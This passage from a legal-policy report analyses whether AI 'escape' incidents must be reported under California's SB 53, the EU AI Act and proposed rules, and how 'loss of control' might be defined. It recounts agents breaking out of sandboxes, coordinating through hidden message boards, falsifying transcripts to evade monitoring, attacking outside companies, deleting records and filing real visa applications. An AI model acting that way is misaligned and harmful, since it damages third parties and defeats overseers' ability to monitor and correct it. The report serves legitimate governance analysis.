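The word "significant" in the directive's definition of an accident is hard to apply to software, because a small data leak can be as serious as a large one. The word would have to refer to what the released information or access makes possible.

The directive's separate treatment of deliberate release may be more useful. When the AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access, it intended the access but not the attacks. Calling the test "contained" would be misleading, since the agents could reach strangers from the start, but "escape" does not fit well either. The test was closer to a field trial, where there is no barrier, so the people in charge have to consider the neighbours before they begin.

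## Which escapes must be reported under laws in force?

Under the remaining definition of escape, a containment breach is whatever the law requires someone to prevent or report. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must report some releases even when nobody falls ill, but most of the reporting duties that American states have placed on AI developers apply only once somebody has been hurt. By this definition, the July intrusion at Hugging Face could be a breach under EU law but not under California law.

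The duties to prevent an escape are fairly loose. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. It doesn't forbid a developer to let a model escape, so what a developer must prevent depends partly on what it has promised in its plan. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The reporting duties are more specific, and most of the legal argument since July has been about them.

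### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four categories:

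| Category | Does the Hugging Face intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, there was no reported injury |
| Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No, the harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, there was no reported injury |
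| A frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Disputed |

A catastrophic risk, in the second category, is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen data could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price could not. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and pay forensic specialists, but nobody has estimated the cost at close to $1 billion.

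SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but its third category requires an injury, so it doesn't cover an escape that injures nobody, however the phrase is read. The injury requirement is odder in the first category, because if a model copied its own weights to a server abroad, the developer would not have to report it under that category unless somebody was injured as a result.

The legislature deliberately narrowed the categories. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists amendments that the bill's sponsors had accepted to satisfy opponents. One limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the analysis, the reporting system is meant to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes. That is hard to do if reports are due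 only after people have been hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would already know about harm on that scale. But it might not know whose model was responsible, as Hugging Face didn't for several days in July, so even a late report could be somewhat useful.

A separate chapter of SB 53, on whistleblowers, has a slightly wider definition that also covers smaller models and theft of weights that leads only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they speak up, but it doesn't add to what the company has to report.

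### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident is reportable only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

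The model must first be a frontier model, which means that its training used more than 10^26 operations. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that public information doesn't show whether the internal model behind most of the attack passed this threshold. The count includes later training on top of an existing model, which makes it more likely that the internal model qualifies. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, might also qualify.

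When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had used deceptive techniques. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means they could find, and nobody had yet said whether they tried to hide it. An investigation that METR and Redwood Research published in August found that agents had falsified some transcripts. This strengthens the case for deception, although the known cases were small tests of whether a record could be changed, which is less serious than changing one to conceal a break-in.

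The wording also requires the deception to have been a way of subverting OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The breakout may not meet this requirement, because the agents got out of the sandbox and past the network controls mainly by exploiting software flaws, which can be done without deceiving anyone. The falsified transcripts fit the wording better, because OpenAI relied on transcripts to see what its agents were doing. The breakout may therefore matter less legally than the transcripts.

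Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets the condition about evaluations. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but only against assigned programs, not to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test elicits finding ways around restrictions, but this would require a very broad reading of the exemption. The exemption fits Claude Mythos Preview's breakout much better, since Anthropic had told the model to attempt it.

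The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena stress that the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They add that hacking ability makes an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models. If every such improvement counted, the condition would exclude very little.

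One could also reasonably argue that the incident met the condition. The condition concerns what an incident demonstrates, so a small loss doesn't decide the question, just as a near miss between two airliners may reveal a serious fault in air traffic control. Hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries to break into another company's live systems, and the statute's list of dangerous conduct includes both the cyberattack and the evasion of OpenAI's control. But SB 53 gives no baseline for "increased" and no measure of "materially", so a developer could honestly reach either conclusion.

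Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also object more broadly that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater danger until someone investigates, which is what reporting is supposed to prompt. Anthropic's July incidents are even less likely to be reportable in California, since its models mostly used a connection that had been left open and there is little sign that they deceived Anthropic. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, which is arguably worse for the victim than much of what happened at Hugging Face.

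If OpenAI owed a report, it could be very short. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, so the researchers who traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents could have sent one. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review those reports. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing.

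### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees them, about serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

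- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

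Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, apply the list to the July intrusion. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. They also see no public evidence of a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. This last point is open to some doubt because the item on fundamental rights, unlike the other three, doesn't contain the word "serious". The agents read rows from private datasets, and if any held personal data, someone could argue that the item applies.

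A breach of personal data would also give the victim a separate duty to report. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that British and European rules on notifying data breaches still apply when the attacker is an AI agent. Hugging Face might therefore have to notify the authorities of an event that OpenAI had no duty to report. A victim can only report a breach it knows about, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

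That leaves harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch say that "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, in which case the July intrusion was not a serious incident. California's statute avoids the problem by including intangible property. But even if the EU's definition did cover data, Hugging Face would be a doubtful example of harm to property, because the agents mostly copied data and left the owners with the originals. The dispute matters more for cases like the deletion of the PocketOS database.

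The Commission has tried to address this difficulty in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Paragraph 103 counts "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Its examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters (its weights).

It isn't obvious that paragraph 103 covers a model that attacks somebody else. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it does, because the prefix "self-" shows that the model can be the one acting. This is rather weak support, since a model that exfiltrates itself is also what gets taken, and its developer still bears the loss. Their better evidence is the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed. It lists cyber offences by models among the risks that signatories must address. Under Measure 9.3, signatories must report if their model's involvement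 "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which describes what happened at Hugging Face fairly well. On 19 July, agents also took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research environment. If that environment counts as the model's infrastructure, paragraph 103 would apply whether or not it covers attacks on others.

Neither document specifies how serious a breach has to be. Bastians and Herbosch point to the number of agents, their success in getting past isolation from the internet and each other, and the falsified transcripts. These are good reasons to worry about the models, but some of them are little evidence of how badly Hugging Face was affected. Neither document is binding. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act, and a court could disagree.

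### Models that were never on the market

Another obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the July intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and the model unreleased.

That conclusion is premature because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, a day after agents had begun reaching the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Bastians and Herbosch point out that both the Act and the Code cover incidents to which a model leads "indirectly", so a reportable model need not be the direct cause. They argue that once Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, OpenAI had to include the internal model in its report, because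 that model was the main attacker and the report would have been nearly worthless without it.

This probably works for July, but it makes the duty to report depend on something close to chance. Roughly 95 per cent of the 700 or so agents in the attack were copies of the internal model, so only about 35 were copies of Sol. If OpenAI had left those 35 out of the test, Hugging Face might have suffered much the same damage, and OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it.

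The Commission has suggested that the Act could also cover internal models. It told MLex in September that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. In October a Commission official gave a different argument, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and the effects reach the EU market, according to a Euronews report that Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* summarises. An agent that left its sandbox but stayed inside its developer's network might be covered under the first argument, which depends on how the company uses the model, but not under the second, which depends on what the model does.

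It is also unclear how the exception for real-world testing applies to accidents. OpenAI meant to test its agents in isolation, but the agents themselves turned the test into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Avoiding such a gap is a sensible aim for the law, but the exemption doesn't mention escapes, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the law already achieves that aim.

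### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the European Commission. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that the notification had arrived, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's staff found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July and the company went public the next day, so it must have contacted the Commission quickly.

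OpenAI did not file a formal report on the RubyGems attack. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv on 18 September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI may not have connected the attack with its own agents until outsiders did, and it said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Bastians and Herbosch add that OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported what they describe as a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

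Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported to the Commission that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. On 7 September Regnier, answering questions about the wiki, said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes this as a report on the wiki. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, citing its own coverage of what appear to be the same remarks. In the remarks quoted in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), Regnier doesn't say which incident the report concerned, and he declined to say when it had arrived. He may have been talking about the Hugging Face report.

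The wiki case would be a useful test of the definition because the agents did a lot but caused little harm. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, and found that some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. TNW points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any reporting deadline applied. It also notes that outside researchers found the activity, and a duty to report does little when the company hasn't noticed it.

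### Purpose or legal certainty?

Bastians and Herbosch want regulators and courts to read the Act according to its purpose. The AI Office needs reports because developers know far more than it does about how their models behave. A literal reading of the definition of "serious incident" might require a provider to report a model that helped to burn down a warehouse, but not one that broke into the live systems of a company serving customers across Europe. The EU's Court of Justice already considers a provision's aims and context as well as its words, and the Code says that a purposive reading is particularly important because AI is developing so fast. The argument is strongest for this definition, since the drafters never adapted it to models.

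The case against a broad, case-by-case reading is that a company should be able to tell from the text what it must do, especially when a mistake could lead to a large fine. Only the Commission enforces these rules against model providers. If it can also stretch their meaning case by case, a company may learn about a duty only after breaching it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He supports strong rules for these models and said the Act would need updating if the testing exemption turned out to be too broad. A wide reading of "property" could also apply more widely than intended, because the same definition covers high-risk systems.

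Much of this conflict concerns penalties. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company therefore loses little by reporting an incident unnecessarily, and it makes sense to read the duty broadly when deciding whether to file. It would be harder to justify using that broad reading to fine a company that had relied on the plain words of the testing exemption before the Commission explained how it would apply them.

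OpenAI would have had a weak case for being unsure whether it had to report the Hugging Face incident, because it had signed a code that specifically mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. The RubyGems incident is less clear, because the agents came out of training, which the exemption may cover, and RubyGems found no evidence that their attempts to steal credentials had worked.

### What is in force in December 2026

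The main duties in California and the EU differ considerably:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Reporting duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | "Without undue delay"; the Code gives 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and from 2 to 15 days for other harms |
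| Detail | Date, reasons, short statement, whether internal use was involved | Under the Code, also the victims, chain of events, model, evidence, response and root cause |
| Follow-up | Optional | Under the Code, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

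California's penalty applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to.

New York and Illinois share California's definition, but their duties may have started on different dates. In July, Arnold and Llerena expected the EU to begin enforcing its rules well before most American states did. So of the three state laws, only California's can safely be treated as binding on OpenAI at the time of the intrusion.

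In Europe, the AI Office has been able to fine model providers since 2 August. By 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks in October, while lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. Hardwareluxx reported that month that the Commission had found no infringement. An ordinary victim has few ways to prompt enforcement, because the public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Insiders can use a separate whistleblower channel, and companies that build products on a provider's model can complain to the Commission.

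Neither definition has changed since July. The Commission's remarks about internal models indicate how it may enforce the Act but don't amend it. In California, an executive order directs state agencies to recommend a wider definition of "critical safety incident", which the legislature would still have to enact. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

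## How would proposed rules define loss of control?

Politicians and researchers have proposed several definitions of loss of control that would make an incident reportable before anybody gets hurt. Some definitions rely on an event that logs could record, such as a model copying its own weights, and others rely on what the model was trying to do. They also differ on whether incidents during tests count and on who decides whether an incident qualifies.

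One minor incident is a useful test of these definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The model did roughly what Anthropic had asked, but in the wrong place. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

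### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. Under the bill, large AI companies would have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
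- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the category for unintended conduct requires harm, and its thresholds are much lower than those in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

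In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples. The system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or get access to its own weights without permission.

An investigator could often check these examples against a log. But they are examples of pursuing an unintended goal, so the investigator would also have to identify the goal, which is hard even if a model can have one. When OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test, they broke into Hugging Face for help with it. They may have been pursuing an intended goal (passing the test) by forbidden means, or an unintended one (cheating). The visa applications raise the same difficulty, because Anthropic did want the model to fill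 in a form.

The definition is also very broad. Suppose a fraudster opens an ordinary account and persuades a model to write phishing emails. The developer didn't intend that goal, so on a literal reading this is a loss of control, even though the model did what the fraudster wanted. The case might fall outside the definition if the fraudster counts as the system's "operator", but the bill doesn't define that word.

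The same definition determines both when a company must report and when the government may intervene. The Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence director. On concluding that there has been a covered incident, the Homeland Security Secretary can order the company to act, for instance by shutting the system down. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Penalties are up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on these orders and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to report.

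A broad definition makes sense for reporting because an unnecessary report does little harm, but an unnecessary shutdown could disrupt every business that relies on the model. The proportionality requirement reduces this risk but leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published advice on handling incidents during training, but companies don't have to follow it.

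### Would the bill cover the July break-in?

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the bill as addressing the problems caused by the July break-in. But the bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters probably didn't have the break-in in mind when they excluded testing.

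Whether the exclusion applies depends partly on the bill's definition of red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to look for flaws. OpenAI's test may have met this definition at first. But once agents were running commands on Hugging Face's live servers, they were in an environment that was neither simulated nor controlled by OpenAI. Anthropic's tests may never have qualified, because their environments were connected to the internet from the start.

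It is unclear how tightly an environment must be closed to count as controlled. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes a separate incident in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. The sandbox's only route to the open internet was an internal service for fetching software packages. If one such channel makes an environment uncontrolled, many ordinary tests would not be red-teaming, but if it doesn't, an environment could count as controlled until an agent gets out.

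Even if the July test had stopped being red-teaming, it could still fall under "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Since red-teaming is structured testing that meets three requirements, "other" structured testing would naturally mean testing that fails at least one of them, for instance because the environment isn't controlled. ExploitGym is plainly structured because it has set challenges. On this reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in, and the bill's definition of red-teaming would make no difference to what companies have to report.

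The government's best argument is that "outside of" testing can mean beyond the limits of a test as well as at another time. If soldiers accidentally shell a village during a firing exercise, the shell lands during the exercise but outside the firing range. Likewise, the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test but was not part of it. Courts also tend to avoid readings that make a definition pointless, and the sponsors' press release supports a wider reading. Still, a company could reasonably conclude that the bill excludes the July break-in, and the sponsors should fix this before relying on the bill to deal with another one.

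Oddly, the exclusion also makes the RubyGems attack more likely to be a covered incident than the break-in at Hugging Face, which seems to have done more damage, because the RubyGems attack arose during training rather than testing. But the government would still have to show that the agents were pursuing an unintended goal, and OpenAI says they were using RubyGems for benign tasks.

### California's order and recommendations

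California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. The order asked state agencies to recommend ways of expanding incident reports to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It did not change the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should include.

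That example makes clear that an incident can count even if it began in a test. But it leaves open whether the incident counts because of the breakout, the agents' unauthorised co-operation or the attack on an outsider. Anthropic's incidents resembled the example mainly in that they involved an attack on an outsider.

Newsom released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says they include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

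The recommendations set a separate, higher threshold for shutdowns. According to UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The company could challenge the order in court. This improves on the federal bill in one respect, because the state could require reports of many minor incidents without gaining the power to shut down a model after each one. California could also act on a serious risk before an incident, whereas the federal bill's emergency power begins only after one has occurred.

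None of this is binding. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Events that anyone can check

LawAI has proposed more specific amendments to SB 53. A developer would have to report each of these events whether or not it caused harm:

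- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of an unreleased model's weights
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

LawAI chose observable events because it doubts that a developer can confidently judge whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the test the present law applies to deception. The proposal would clearly cover the July break-in, and it would cover Anthropic's incidents as cyberattacks even though the models mostly didn't have to circumvent anything. It would also apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of the computing power used to train them, so nobody would need to know how OpenAI had trained its internal model.

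Observable categories still need limits. If "an autonomous cyberattack" included attacks on targets set up to be attacked, OpenAI would have had to report ordinary ExploitGym runs in which every agent followed its instructions. An attack should count only if the target's owner had not agreed to it, which an investigator can usually establish without determining the model's intent.

The visa applications don't fit any of the four categories well. LawAI would cover some such cases by requiring developers to report near misses, as well as any other incident they believe matters for public safety, public health or national security. It argues that the requirement based on belief creates little legal uncertainty, because a developer knows what it believes. That is true, but a developer could avoid having to report an incident under this requirement by not thinking hard about whether it matters.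 LawAI also proposes requiring developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage them from ignoring problems.

LawAI would also let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation. The federal bill has regulators update the definitions of which companies and systems it covers, but not the definition of a covered incident. This is a significant weakness, because hardly anyone listing categories in 2025 would have thought to include a message board run by agents inside a package repository.

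Any duty on frontier developers will miss some incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer might have no log of what it did. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

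### Catastrophes and weakened claims

Safety researchers often use "loss of control" for something far worse than the July break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI took twelve days to find out what its agents were doing but then quarantined the main model, so by this definition it had not lost control, or at least not for long.

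In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition because he is writing about catastrophe, and acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on a definition. It suits emergency planning but would be a poor trigger for reports, because a regulator who first heard of a problem when control was already impossible to regain could do little with the information.

Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which is caused by the wider setup, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and planned escalation against an adversary, because an adversary adapts to whatever people do. This is a good reason to consider something like intent, but officials could look for the adaptation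 itself. For example, OpenAI blocked its agents' known routes after 4 July, but this was not enough, whatever the agents intended, because they had a new message board a day after testing restarted.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more original definition. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risks, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. Similarly, a crack under a 30-tonne lorry would weaken engineers' claim that a bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries, even if the bridge stayed up.

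If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not communicate with one another, such a rule might have required it to report a problem in May. The first note in the package repository, on 12 May, would have weakened that claim two months before the break-in. Similarly, the visa applications would have weakened any claim that Anthropic's test models act only on practice systems. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would have to be extended to internal use to cover these cases. He notes that developers could in principle write such arguments for internal models too.

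The weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the claims. A company that promises little would have little to report, and it is hard to show that a vague claim has been weakened. Someone other than the developer would need to check that the case makes specific claims about containment, including what the barriers are supposed to stop.

| Proposal | What counts | Is harm necessary? | Tests | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
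|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Interference with shutdown, concealment, unintended goals or serious harm | Only for one category | Excludes "structured testing" | The company reports; Homeland Security can order action | Introduced, not law |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack | Not in the example given | The example began in a test | Agencies recommend; legislators define | Recommendations released, no change in the law |
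| LawAI's amendments | Mostly observable events, plus near misses | Not for the main categories | Include incidents like Hugging Face | The developer reports; the state can investigate | Proposal |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nobody has control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No, but implies grave danger | Draws no distinction | Nobody in particular | Research definition |
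| Ortega's incident regime | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's case | No | Covers only deployed systems | The developer writes the claims; an agency investigates | Proposal |

### Too many reports, too little candour, fewer tests

Regulators may not want reports of every event that a broad definition would cover. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is reasonable because AI systems do so much. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when it looked for further incidents. If one in a million had contained a reportable near miss, Anthropic alone would have filed about 480 reports. By comparison, American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens and toxins reported 273 releases in 2024.

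That is a reason to sort reports by urgency rather than to go without them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence, which it can't do if hardly anything is reportable. LawAI proposes quarterly risk reports from large developers, with an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported. A state could let developers list minor near misses in the quarterly report and require an immediate report when an agent enters an outsider's system.

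A company may also be less candid if it expects a report to bring trouble. According to Fischer and Presta, the European AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. Other disclosures came late. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. These delays happened under the present rules, so lenient treatment alone is unlikely to make companies report promptly.

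In an article on the EU's rules, also published by LawAI, Bastians and Herbosch suggest borrowing the idea of a safe harbour from aviation, where people who report an incident get protection from sanctions. They also describe a milder version, in which the AI Office would treat a company that reports all its incidents as acting in good faith and would concentrate on monitoring it rather than punishing it. Either version would need to exclude claims by victims, because otherwise a company that damaged somebody's systems could avoid compensating them by reporting the incident. Protection from regulatory fines alone would still give companies a reason to report.

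Someone also has to check the reports. Mission Local points out that the outside investigators OpenAI let in after July had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew and when. LawAI's proposal would let the state compel records and testimony, and would require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

The strongest argument for excluding tests is that developers might otherwise run fewer of them or make them easier. A developer that stops testing for dangerous behaviour will have a cleaner record but know less about its models. Bastians and Herbosch note that the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing, so developers who sell the most capable models in Europe can't give it up. The concern is more serious elsewhere, especially if a failed test could lead to a shutdown order.

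Instead of exempting everything that happens during a test, the rules could exempt only conduct that the testers had asked for, on systems whose owners had agreed to it. This would exempt Claude Mythos Preview's breakout, because Anthropic had told it to get out, but not its unrequested posts about the breakout. It would also exempt an OpenAI agent's attack on its assigned program, while the attack on Hugging Face would remain reportable.

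## Can an AI system intend or know that it is escaping?

Most of the definitions considered so far don't require a state of mind. An investigator can learn from a log that an agent crossed a barrier, and from the owner that it had no permission. But a prisoner escapes only if he knows he is leaving custody, and the AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control by the goal a system pursues. To apply rules like these to a model, someone has to decide what it means for a model to know or intend something, and what counts as evidence that it does.

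### What "intend" could mean

On one view, only a conscious mind can intend anything, so a model that writes about leaving its sandbox has no plan that means anything to it and has only produced a likely sequence of words. Some lawyers conclude that a human must always be responsible, a position that Gervais and Nay call "metaphysical denial" in *The Phantom Agent*. They cite the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. Requiring consciousness avoids attributing wishes to simple devices such as thermostats. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, and the requirement treats all models alike, even if one stops when it learns that something is forbidden and another carries on.

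A functional account instead defines intention by what a system's behaviour depends on. In its simplest form, a system intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not produced that outcome. A man who carries an umbrella to keep dry would leave it at home if it let in the rain. He would still carry it if it didn't tire his arm, so he intends to keep dry but doesn't intend the tired arm. The same test works for a person, a dog or a program, and it doesn't determine what any of them feels. An obvious objection is that, by this test, a robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from the stairs intends not to fall. That is a good reason not to assign blame based on this test alone, but the account can still help predict what a system will do when circumstances change.

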